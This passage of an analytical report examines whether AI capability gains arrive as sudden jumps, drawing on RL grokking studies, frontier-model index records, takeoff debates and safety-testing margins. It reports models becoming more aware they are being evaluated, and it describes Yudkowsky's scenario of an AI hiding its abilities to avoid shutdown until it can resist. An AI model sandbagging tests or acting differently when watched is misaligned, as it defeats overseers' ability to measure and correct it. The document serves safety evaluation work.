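The paper also proposes a way to track progress without running benchmarks. OLMoE sends each piece of text through a small selection of its components, and these routes became more alike and more consistent during training. Both trends correlated with benchmark accuracy (absolute correlation above 0.92), but the calculation uses at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will correlate.

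None of this is a jump in capability. Li, Fan and Zhou say that global grokking, in which performance on most test questions improves at the same time after a delay, cannot be found in language-model pretraining. But their results suggest that a model can keep improving at some tasks after its loss on related text has stopped falling.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's climb

In the kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, a language model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a curve from such a run in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company trained R1-Zero from an existing base model with reinforcement learning alone, using 32 questions and 16 attempts per question at each training step.

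Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The odds of a correct answer increased 19-fold, or by 2.9 logits. The score rose by an average of 6 percentage points per thousand training steps. The published curve shows a climb over thousands of steps, but testing only the first and last versions would have shown a single jump of 62 points.

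The one clear jump came at step 8,200, 79% of the way through the run, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The model's score and the length of its answers both rose abruptly. DeepSeek could anticipate this jump because it made the change itself. The effect resembles that of a better harness, except that the model also kept training under the new limit.

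DeepSeek-AI also reports an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often as it reconsidered its work. This changed the style of its reasoning, but isn't by itself evidence that it could solve harder problems.

### Tasks that the model never solves at first

R1-Zero started with some ability, but in *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model starts with none. They gave puzzles to a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open language model. For each puzzle, the model had to write a program, in a language they had invented, that recognises a particular pattern of colours. It solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each.

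When the researchers rewarded only complete solutions, the model learned nothing. They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 training steps, and the model still produced almost no complete solutions.

The successful method gave partial credit during a warm-up, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

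In a second experiment, the same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could already solve a few of the problems, so the researchers rewarded only complete solutions from the start. The success rate stayed near zero until around step 200 of 300, then jumped to about 70%. On combinations that were not in the training problems, such as a moving box with gravity, it rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%, but it stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

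Sun and colleagues call these rises grokking, but they differ from grokking in arithmetic. Power's network had nearly perfect accuracy on its training examples during the delay, whereas Qwen3 was failing at its training problems too. A developer could therefore see the rise in the training reward, but only by tracking each type of problem separately, because a few hard problems have little effect on the average in a large mixture.

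Such a rise also depends on the training method. The rise came sooner when training reused earlier successful attempts. Practice on a related kind of pattern puzzle could replace the warm-up, but practice on number puzzles of similar difficulty could not. On one harder type of puzzle, the model never produced a complete solution, even with the warm-up.

### Why sparse reward delays progress

A reward is sparse if the model earns it only for a complete success. DeepSeek and Sun and colleagues both used a training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. It changes the model according to each attempt's advantage:

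advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a success, compared with 93% at a rate of 15.6%, which was R1-Zero's starting score on AIME. A higher success rate therefore speeds up learning, which raises the success rate further.

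A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one number, the logit of the success rate p, describes the model's skill at a task. In the most basic form of reinforcement learning, each training step raises that logit in proportion to p(1 − p). The time needed to go from 0.1% to 90% then divides up like this:

| Success rate | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 88% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% |
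| 10% to 90% | 3% |

With groups of 16 attempts and the advantage formula above, the shares are about 86%, 10% and 4%. The same learning rule applies throughout, so a long plateau followed by a steep rise doesn't show that the model suddenly discovered a new strategy. Plotting the success rate in logits would not smooth the curve, because the rate rises by 2.3 logits in the first 88% of the time and by 4.4 in the last 3%.

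In this model, the rise is predictable if a developer can measure very low success rates. While successes are rare, 1/p, where p is the success rate, falls by about the same amount at each training step. If the rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% in 500 steps, the steep rise should come after roughly 500 more. But telling those two rates apart would take many thousands of attempts, and a standard benchmark would probably show 0% both times. Real training is also noisier, and an AI model with no chance of success would never start to improve.

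### When easier problems lead to harder ones

Training on a mixture of problems can prevent the plateau. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies this mathematically for tasks that chain several operations. It assumes that a small model already knows each operation and receives a reward only for the right final answer.

In their theory, the important quantity is the ratio between the lengths of neighbouring tasks. By the same reasoning as for AISI's 32-step attack, a model that completes the shorter task with probability q will complete one R times as long with probability q^R:

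| Success on the shorter task | Twice as long | 10 times as long | 50 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

If the next task is only twice as long, the model starts to succeed at it while still learning the shorter one, so progress is steady. If it is 50 times as long, the model must almost perfect the shorter task before it has much success on the longer one. By then it is learning very slowly, because at a 99% success rate all 16 attempts succeed in 85% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Progress therefore plateaus and then jumps.

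Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. Models moved steadily from easy problems to hard ones when the lengths were closely spaced, but when the gaps were large, performance on the longer numbers either stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, or never improved.

A developer who trains on a wide range of problems should therefore see fewer late jumps, though a jump is still possible for a skill much harder than the rest of the training mixture. Feedback on intermediate steps also helps. In the theory, a model that learns from worked solutions can learn chains of steps that are too long for it to learn from final answers alone.

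### Evaluation awareness during a run

Reinforcement learning can also change how a model behaves when people test it. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, or by 2.5 logits, between an early and a late checkpoint of an experimental OpenAI run that aimed only to improve capabilities.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk, also includes the late rate, and its summary says that awareness "jumped". Two checkpoints can't show whether the rise was sudden. With eleven evenly spaced checkpoints, a rise that happened entirely between two consecutive ones would have taken at most a tenth of the period.

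The increase does not seem limited to that run. In a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied similar reasoning that had increased during capabilities training in OpenAI's o3 and newer models. Hobbhahn quotes Anthropic as saying that awareness also rose during the training of Claude Opus 4.5. He adds that it increased during a small training run meant to reduce deception, even though the researchers had removed examples mentioning it from part of the training data.

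These are measures of behaviour, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. They still matter for capability testing because if a model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested, a change in its score may reflect a change in awareness instead of skill.

### How many late jumps are on record?

If "late" means after the first fifth of a run, these studies and the pretraining studies contain four clear late jumps in the benchmark or task scores of language models:

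| Model and task | When the jump came | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Index-1.9B, exam questions | 36% of the way through pretraining | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, AIME | 79% of the way through reinforcement learning | DeepSeek doubled the length limit |
| Qwen3, colour-pattern puzzles | After about 450 training steps with reward only for complete solutions | Sparse reward |
| Qwen3, bouncing-ball programs | About 67% of the way through reinforcement learning | Sparse reward |

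The count leaves out the small arithmetic networks, OLMoE's sorted groups of questions and the rise in evaluation awareness. It also leaves out the Pythia runs, where a model could pass a single prompt for the first time late in training. Counting each of those as a jump would make the total much larger.

The four jumps come from three models, and two of them come from experiments on problems the researchers chose for their difficulty. Sun and colleagues also describe several training runs in which the rise never happened. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the only one of the three models that was close to the frontier at release, and its one clear jump followed a change its developer made.

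Outsiders could have seen a late jump in few other runs. Pythia, OLMo-2 and OLMoE have public checkpoints from much of their pretraining, but they are far from the frontier. For more capable models, the published comparisons within a run cover two checkpoints each of OpenAI's experimental model and Claude Mythos Preview.

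## What distribution of jump sizes does the record support?

The evidence falls into five groups, which measure the size and frequency of jumps in different ways.

| Evidence | Unit of size | Counted per | Cases | Frequency of jumps | Largest jump | Likely error in the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier technologies (AI Impacts) | Years ahead of trend | Trend or data point | 38 trends | Large robust jumps in 32% of trends and 1.4% of data points | About 10,000 years (Eiffel Tower) | Too high, because researchers chose trends that seemed likely to jump |
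| Successive frontier models | ECI points | New record | 17 steps | 12% of steps exceed 5 points | 6.6 points (o1-mini) | Too low, because rivals' releases split large steps and the series leaves out the step up to GPT-4 |
| Single benchmarks | Percentage points or logits | New record | 3 histories | No fair count | 32.5 points or 1.7 logits between ARC-AGI-3 record-holders | Too high, because the benchmarks were new and very hard |
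| Models of increasing size | Rise from chance level | Task, over a ninefold increase in compute | 210 tasks | At most about 13% of tasks | No common scale | Too high, because of strict scoring and gaps between model sizes |
| Checkpoints within a run | Task score | No known denominator | 4 late jumps in 3 models | Unknown | From under 1% to nearly 100% (Qwen3 on colour puzzles) | Too high, because researchers write about runs in which something changed |

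The rows that contain counts can't be combined into a meaningful probability. Adding them up would give 12 of 38 trends, 2 of 17 steps and 28 of 210 tasks, or 42 cases out of 265 (16%). But a technology trend can cover centuries, an ECI step takes about ten weeks on average, and the 28 tasks all come from one pair of models. BIG-bench would also supply 79% of the cases only because it has so many tasks.

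The standard for a jump also differs widely between rows. None of the 17 ECI steps comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The ECI row is the only one with a common scale, a clear denominator and no selection for sudden change, so it is the best basis for estimating a distribution.

### How much can random shocks explain?

Progress is never perfectly even. Before calling a step a jump, we need to know how large the ordinary irregularities are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

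y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average change per year, and n(t) is a random shock from a normal distribution with standard deviation K. The shocks last, so after an unusually good year, the next year's progress starts from the new level. In the more common model, a straight line with noise around it, the next point should fall back towards the line.

The researchers tested the random walk on 53 technologies. They took a past date, estimated μ and K from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast the following years. They repeated this for every possible date, which produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. With m past changes, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead should be:

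K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from error in the estimate of μ. Because K is also an estimate, very large errors should be more common than under a normal distribution. With five past changes, a one-year step must differ from its expected size by about 3 K to be among the most extreme 5%, compared with 2 K when the history is very long.

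The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The model fit well once Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each shock carry over into the next year's change. This implies a correlation of 0.45 between changes in neighbouring years, so large steps tend to come in pairs. Some of this correlation may come from using yearly average prices, which split a sudden mid-year fall into two smaller ones.

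Fast-moving technologies also had larger shocks. The table uses the paper's estimates for three of them:

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | One typical shock (K), in years of progress | Ten years ahead of trend, in typical shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.5 | 21 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 1.5 | 7 |
| Aluminium | 2% | 4 | 2.5 |

A ten-year threshold is therefore a much stricter test for some technologies than for others. Random shocks alone would put aluminium ten years ahead of trend about once every 160 years. Even a shock four times the usual size, which would be extremely rare, would put transistors only two years ahead.

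The ECI's 17 steps give average progress of 11.2 points a year and a typical yearly shock of 5.3 points. That shock equals about half a year of progress, as it does for transistors.

### Were the reasoning models more than noise?

We can apply the same test to each ECI step, with an adjustment for the uneven gaps between records. If a step takes τ years and the earlier record covers T years, its distance from the expected size, in typical errors, is:

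(step − μτ) / (K × √(τ + τ²/T))

The four steps before o1-mini span 1.27 years and give μ = 3.0 and K = 3.1. With these values, the model predicts a gain of 0.7 points over the next 84 days, with a typical error of 1.6 points. The actual gain was 6.6 points, which is 3.7 typical errors above the prediction. With so little history, random shocks would produce a gain at least that large 1.7% of the time.

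That is unusual but not decisive, because the chance that at least one of the thirteen steps from o1-mini onwards would be this surprising is about 20%. By December 2024 the model had been adjusted for the first large step, so its probability of a gain as large as o1's was 15%.

If scores instead follow a straight line with noise, the noise can explain o1-mini but not o1, whereas the random walk can explain both because its shocks last. Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction band around its line for non-reasoning models. In mid-September 2024 the band ran from about 127 to 138, and o1-mini was inside it at 136.6. In mid-December it ran from 129 to 139, and o1 was well above it at 142.7. Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to February 2025, so nobody could have used this band at the time.

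Errors in the index add further doubt. Given the 90% interval for o1-mini's score, its step could plausibly be anything from 3 to 8 points.

The reported score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 may be a stronger candidate for a jump. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the model's release to 9 November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. If the model beat the previous record by 8 points, a gain that large had about a 1% chance under the random walk fitted to the 17 earlier steps.

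### How records arrive

A record series contains only the attempts that beat all earlier ones. If every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, the nth attempt has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so records become rarer as attempts accumulate. On average, 27 attempts would produce 3.9 records, including the first attempt.

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) compared real records with this baseline. They collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including superconductors, Formula 1 racing and AI. The AI data covers 10,439 algorithms for 385 tasks, or about 27 per task.

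In all nine areas, records came faster than the baseline predicts, but more slowly than if every attempt had the same chance of success. They also came in bursts separated by long gaps. The longer an area had gone without a record, the longer the remaining wait usually was.

Yin and Wang explain this with two kinds of attempt. A radical attempt starts afresh, while an incremental one changes a single component of the best existing solution. Each success moves the search to a new component, which may still be easy to improve, so one record makes another more likely. After n attempts, Q of them since the last record, the chance of waiting at least w more is approximately:

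1/(1 + w/n) × 1/(1 + w/Q)

After 100 attempts, the chance of waiting at least ten more for the next record is 45% if the last record came ten attempts ago, but 76% if it came fifty attempts ago. If records arrived independently at a constant rate, the time since the last one would make no difference.

The ECI offers only weak evidence of such bursts, because the evidence for very long waits depends on one model, GPT-4. It held the lead for 352 days, or 30% of the 1,183 days between the first and last records. If records came independently at a constant rate, the longest of 17 waits would take up at least that share about 6% of the time. But the other 16 waits, which range from 16 to 104 days, are more even than such a random process would produce.

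Yin and Wang also suggest that secrecy makes progress more dependent on leaps. In a series of programming competitions, contestants set about 2.3 times as many records during periods when everyone could see the best solution as during periods when they couldn't. Yin and Wang predict that AI companies without access to the best model will face a similar barrier, because they can't make small improvements to it.

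If so, a company should need a larger step to take the record from a rival than to break its own. The ECI doesn't show this. Of the 17 steps, the nine that took the record from another company had a median gain of 2.0 points, and the eight in which a company beat its own record had a median gain of 1.8 points. With so few steps, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

Yin and Wang measure when records occur and how many there are, not how large they are. Their results are a reason to doubt that steps are independent, but they don't show how often a very large step should occur.

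### The chance that the next step is large

Two of the 17 ECI steps exceed 5 points, so the simplest estimate for the next step is 2/17, or 12%. The Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption about an unknown probability, makes some allowance for the small sample. In effect, it adds half a jump and half an ordinary step to the data:

(2 + 0.5) / (17 + 1) = 13.9%

The 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 33%. At the average pace of about five records a year, this gives a 49% chance of at least one step above 5 points in the next year.

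No step exceeds 7 points. If each step had a chance p of doing so, the chance of seeing none in 17 would be:

(1 − p)^17

If each step has probability p of being a jump, the chance of seeing no jumps in 17 steps falls below 5% when p is above 16%, so 16% is a 95% upper bound on p. The posterior mean under a Jeffreys prior is much lower, at 0.5/18 or 2.8%, but it depends almost entirely on the half a jump that the prior adds. A flat prior, which adds one whole jump and one whole ordinary step, nearly doubles the estimate to 5.3%. The same change of prior raises the estimate for steps above 5 points only from 13.9% to 15.8%.

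These calculations assume that the steps are independent and equally likely to be large. The o1-mini and o1 steps, the two largest of the 17, may not be independent, since both followed from the same new way of training models. This shared cause is a reason to treat them as one event. They also came one after the other, but that is weaker evidence, because the two largest of 17 steps would be neighbours 12% of the time in a random order.

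Combining them would make jumps rarer but larger. There would be one jump in 16 steps, a gain of 12.7 points in six months. The chance of a step above 5 points would fall from 14% to 9%, while the chance of a step above 7 points would rise from 3% to 9%.

Other choices about which steps to include also matter:

| Series | Steps | Above 5 points | Chance for next step | Above 7 points | Chance for next step |
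|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI records, March 2023 to June 2026 | 17 | 2 | 14% | 0 | 3% |
| Same, with o1-mini and o1 combined | 16 | 1 | 9% | 1 | 9% |
| Only the steps after o1 | 11 | 0 | 4% | 0 | 4% |
| All 17, plus the steps to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 19 | 4 | 22.5% | 2 | 12.5% |
| All 17, plus the three reported records of autumn 2026 | 20 | 3 | 17% | 1 | 7% |
| Claude Opus models, from Opus 4 to Opus 5 | 6 | 2 | 36% | 0 | 7% |

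The fourth row mixes two editions of the index, and the fifth is valid only if the later scores are on the same scale and no other model held the record in between. Claude Opus 5.5 may have held it. According to TecAdmin, that model was slightly less capable than Fable 5.2 in most of Anthropic's tests.

The estimate for the Opus models is the most relevant to a developer planning tests of its own models, but its 95% interval runs from 8% to 71%. It also excludes the much larger step from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4, which took fifteen months. Including it would raise the estimated chance of a step of more than 5 points to 44%, and of more than 7 points to 19%. None of the five steps between OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded 5 points. Adding them to the six Opus steps in the table gives two steps of more than 5 points out of eleven, and an estimated chance of 21%.

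### Two curves that fit the same steps

For steps much larger than any on record, the answer depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. Eight of the 17 steps exceed 2 points. We can fit two common curves to those eight, where x is a size of at least 2 points:

Thin tail: P(step > x) = 8/17 × e^(−(x − 2)/1.48)

Heavy tail: P(step > x) = 8/17 × (2/x)^2.19

On the thin-tailed curve, which is exponential, each extra point cuts the chance by about half. The heavy-tailed curve is a power law, where the chance falls by a factor of about 4.6 each time the size doubles, so very large steps remain much more likely than on the exponential curve.

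| Size of the next step | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 points | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Above 7 points | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Above 10 points | 0.2% (1 in 470) | 1.4% (1 in 72) |
| Above 20 points | 0.00025% (1 in 400,000) | 0.3% (1 in 330) |

At the current trend of 14 points a year, 10 points is about nine months of progress and 20 points is about 17 months. The curves are almost equal at 5 points but differ by a factor of six or seven at 10 points and about 1,200 at 20 points.

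We can't determine from the data which curve is right, because the eight steps are only 1.2 times as probable under the heavy-tailed curve as under the thin-tailed one. Both curves give a lower chance of a step above 5 points than the Jeffreys estimate does, because they smooth over the gap between the fifteen steps of up to 3.2 points and the two above 6.

The absence of a step above 10 points doesn't help much either in distinguishing the thin tail from the heavy one. The chance of seeing no such step in 17 is 96% with the thin tail and 79% with the heavy tail. Even with the heavy tail, such a step should occur only about once every 14 years at the current pace of releases.

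The eight steps also don't determine the shape of the heavy tail. Its estimated exponent is 2.19, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 3.9. Across that range, the chance of a step above 20 points varies from 1 in 19 to 1 in 19,000.

Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in their forecast errors. This is useful evidence because they chose technologies mainly because data were available, not because they expected jumps. But their test has limited power to detect a heavy tail. With only five past changes to estimate K, their method already predicts an error five times the typical size about once in 130 forecasts.

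Their simulations also showed that heavy-tailed shocks would increase forecast errors mainly at short range. The real one- and two-year errors were somewhat larger than the model predicted, though still within its margin of error. So the results are compatible with occasional large shocks, provided those shocks are too rare to dominate forecasts many years ahead.

### How much weight should technology history get?

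Even the distinction between thin and heavy tails depends on the unit. If 5 ECI points still correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, as they did when the index launched, a 20-point step would make the horizon about 16 times as long. The thin-tailed exponential curve in ECI points would then become a heavy-tailed power law in hours, because each extra point multiplies the horizon by the same amount.

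Jumps in the history of technology have a much heavier tail than either curve, at least when measured in years. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, and 39 of those were at least a hundred years. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore reduced the number of jumps by a factor of only 2.3. On the heavy-tailed ECI curve, it reduces the chance of a jump by a factor of about 150. The record for the greatest altitude reached by a human-made object includes six jumps of between 11 and 1,693 years. Some of this spread comes from slow or poorly documented earlier progress.

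If ECI steps above 5 points became rarer with size at the same rate as those historical jumps, a 14% chance of exceeding 5 points would imply an 11% chance of exceeding 10 and an 8.5% chance of exceeding 20. This is only an illustration, since there is no fixed conversion between ECI points and years ahead of trend.

Someone might reasonably give this pattern a little weight and the thin-tailed ECI curve the rest:

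| Weight on technology history | Chance that the next step exceeds 20 points |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 400,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 10% | 1 in 120 |
| 50% | 1 in 24 |

Even a 1% weight makes a 20-point step more than 300 times as likely. Almost all of the estimated chance then comes from a judgement about how relevant pyramids, telegraphs and atomic bombs are to AI, rather than from the 17 steps.

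## How far does that distribution apply to a frontier run?

The ECI distribution describes steps between finished models, but a developer in the middle of a run needs to know about steps between checkpoints. A new release usually combines more compute with new data, new training methods and often more reasoning time per question. Steps between two checkpoints of one run should usually be smaller, because most of these factors stay the same and less time passes.

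However, a run starts from random weights and has to pass through every level below the frontier. The ECI record before GPT-3.5 was roughly 110, so a run that ends at 160 gains at least 50 points, or 25 times the median release step. Most of this rise matters little for safety, because it only takes the model to levels older models reached long ago.

Suppose that each doubling of training adds 2.5 points, as it did between models in the invented series used earlier to define a jump. A model trained with four times its predecessor's compute would match the predecessor about a quarter of the way through the run, and the other three quarters would add only 5 points. If the developer tested it after every tenth of the run, the later steps would be small:

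| Part of the run | 10% to 20% | 20% to 30% | 50% to 60% | 90% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of training | 1 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Gain in points | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

This calculation covers only pretraining, but reinforcement learning comes later and can add a great deal of capability, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If a frontier model passes the old frontier during reinforcement learning, a smooth pretraining curve provides little reassurance.

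Release steps are still useful because they measure how far above its predecessor a run ends. If a level of concern is 5 points above the developer's last model and the new model finishes 2 points above that model, the run never reached the level, however unevenly it climbed. This assumes that no checkpoint was more capable than the finished model. The distribution of release steps therefore helps estimate whether a run will cross the level, while the steps between checkpoints determine how much warning the developer gets.

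Katja Grace of AI Impacts is mainly interested in release steps. In a reply quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, she says that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than a previous one. She doesn't see why a jump during training would matter if the finished system is no further ahead. That is reasonable for someone forecasting AI's effect on the world, but a developer that has to improve its security before a model becomes dangerous also needs to know when in the run the model will reach that point.

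### Why steps might stay small

The main arguments about jumps come from a debate over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, would transform the world gradually or suddenly. Many of these arguments also apply to a single training run.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues for gradual change. He thinks a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he adds that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect on the world. He thinks history supports this argument well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

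Investment also matters to Christiano's view. In an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argued that big improvements are easier to make where people have spent little. He estimated that DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, improved on earlier Go programs by a few years of progress, and he attributed the jump to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers. Once many companies are spending heavily on the same technology, one company should find it harder to pull so far ahead. He accepted that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total investment went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

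AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) makes a related argument about effort. If guns fired at 100 metres per second, and one that reached 500 would be a hundred times as useful, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make it. The new gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so value for money would not jump by much.

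This is weaker reassurance for a safety evaluator than for an economist. In the example, the speed of the gun still jumps fivefold. Nuclear weapons also brought a jump in power but not clearly in value for money. Evaluators care about what a model can do, so they need to worry about jumps in technical performance even if the model is poor value for money.

Another reason to expect small steps is that general capability is made up of many skills. If an index gave equal weight to 100 skills and a model suddenly mastered one of them, its score would rise by at most one percentage point. A jump in the index is therefore unlikely, but a developer could still see a jump in the one skill that makes a model dangerous.

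### Why a step might be much larger

Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, accepts that some underlying quantity may change smoothly, but objects that the results may not. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out, and the number of neutrons falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If the ratio is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the reaction runs away, and the number grows by about the same factor.

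A model's test score might rise by an ordinary amount just as the model becomes able to do something very harmful. A margin based only on typical increases would not help if the developer had set the level of concern at the wrong score.

Yudkowsky also argues that adding one missing component can make many abilities possible. He says AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology, but its results broke the trend in Go. His main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but nothing close to a tenth of humans' effect on the world.

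Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at both. AI developers are trying to make their models useful, so they should find such changes early. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. The company's sales would soar once it set one up, but few companies make that mistake.

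Yudkowsky answers that small changes with very wide effects evidently exist, whatever evolution was selecting for. That seems right, and it suggests that a large jump is possible, but we can't reliably estimate from a single case in evolution how often AI developers will come across such a change.

Nate Soares, who shares much of Yudkowsky's view, expects the main gains to come from new systems that learn faster than old ones. In the comments that also quote Grace, he points out that nobody claims AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had massive jumps in its learning curve. Its designers had rebuilt the system, and the new version improved much faster than AlphaGo had. If a frontier run improved this way, closely spaced checkpoints might show a smooth rise, but a developer who tested once a month could still see an enormous jump between tests.

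Progress could also speed up because AI helps with AI research. Christiano expects this, but thinks AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. In one scenario he described, AI doubles the speed of research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. None of these steps has to be a jump, but a testing schedule based on the old pace would soon be out of date.

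A sudden increase in spending could also cause a jump. Nuclear weapons, for instance, followed a huge wartime programme. If the compute used in frontier runs normally grows fourfold a year, a run with 100 times as much as the year before would fit about 3.3 years of growth into one. Developers should find this one of the easiest kinds of jump to anticipate, because they decide how much compute to use. Outsiders may not know that such a run is under way.

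Finally, a capable model might hide its abilities. Astral Codex Ten describes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI that expected people to shut it down could pretend to be weaker until it was strong enough to resist. Its scores would rise slowly, then jump when it stopped pretending. Testing more often would not reveal the hidden progress if the model underperformed on every test.

Christiano and Yudkowsky partly agree. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which AI transforms the world suddenly.

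### What the first reasoning models showed

OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, give some evidence on these disagreements.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a weak version of a new method appears before a strong one. No weak version came first on the ECI, where the first reasoning models on the index also produced the largest step in the record. However, OpenAI must have had weaker checkpoints of these models, and DeepSeek later published a curve for a similar method that climbed over thousands of training steps. The developer may therefore have seen a gradual climb where outsiders saw a jump. The public record of releases fits Yudkowsky's view better, but the little we know about checkpoints favours Christiano's.

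The reasoning models were a weaker example of one component improving everything, because they improved a lot on the ECI but only a little on METR's time horizon.

The step also shows that heavy investment doesn't prevent jumps, since several large companies were already competing to build the best language model. That investment may have limited the size of this jump. The one-off rise equalled about nine months of progress at the old rate, compared with the few years Christiano estimated for AlphaGo. Google took the ECI record six months after o1-mini came out.

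Soares's idea of steeper curves fits best. After reasoning models arrived, the ECI record rose more than twice as fast as before, although new benchmarks may explain part of the change. We can't tell from the scores whether a sudden rise in resources contributed, because they don't show how much OpenAI had increased its spending.

In 2018 AI Impacts said it would expect more jumps near AGI if it saw a substantial jump in recent AI progress on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Developers had certainly been trying to improve language models, but it is debatable whether a jump of nine months is substantial. Nine months is far below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used for its historical trends, but longer than the gap between most safety tests. Although this jump is only one event, it gives a developer planning those tests good reason to expect others like it.

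### Choosing a margin

Suppose a developer sets an alarm 3 ECI points below a level of concern, and its latest model scores just below the alarm. If the next model gains as much as one of the 17 past record-setters did, how likely is it to pass both the alarm and the level of concern at once?

| Margin | Record steps that would have crossed it | Steps between Claude Opus models, from Opus 4 to Opus 5 | Time to cover the margin at 14 points a year |
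|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 of 17 (18%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 11 weeks |
| 7 points | 0 of 17 | 0 of 6 | 6 months |

With a 3-point margin, the steps to o1-mini, o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro would have taken the model past the level without triggering the alarm first. None of the steps would have done so with a 7-point margin, although the estimates above put the chance of a larger step at about 3%. The Opus figures are more relevant to a single company.

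At the current pace of progress, the wider margin would require the developer to prepare its safeguards about six months before an average model needed them, compared with 11 weeks for the narrower one. If AI research doubled that pace, the same 7 points would equal only about three months of progress.

Measurement error also reduces the margin. A typical 90% interval on the ECI extends about 2.5 points either side of the score, so a model that appears to be 3 points below the level could be only half a point below it. The 17 recorded steps already include some of this error, so subtracting all 2.5 points would be too cautious. Even so, 3 points is a small margin if a model turns out unexpectedly good.

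A developer could also test more often instead of widening the margin. The table shows what would happen if it divided each of the 17 record steps into equal testing intervals:

| Testing intervals per step | Largest rise between tests, if gains are gradual | Steps with a rise above 3 points, if gains are gradual | Steps with a rise above 3 points, if each gain comes all at once | Longest delay before a test, for an 84-day step |
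|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 points | 3 | 3 | 84 days |
| 2 | 3.3 points | 2 | 3 | 42 days |
| 3 | 2.2 points | 0 | 3 | 28 days |
| 6 | 1.1 points | 0 | 3 | 14 days |

If gains are gradual, three intervals are enough for a 3-point margin to cover every step in the record. More tests don't make an abrupt jump smaller, but they reveal it sooner, which leaves less time for the model to cause harm before anyone knows what it can do.

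The table spreads each gain over the whole time between releases. In a real run, the new model spends the early part of its training reaching its predecessor's level, so the developer should concentrate its tests in the later part. The developer might have to test extremely often to catch an abrupt change while it is happening. Some of the changes seen in pretraining took about 1% of a run, or less than a day in a 90-day run, and many tests that rely on human experts take longer.

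The ECI is also only a stand-in for tests of specific dangerous capabilities. A developer worried about cyberattacks needs a margin on cyberattack tests, where small gains in reliability can have large effects, as with AISI's 32-step attack. Measuring partial progress would give the developer more warning than counting only completed attacks.

### What developers do between releases

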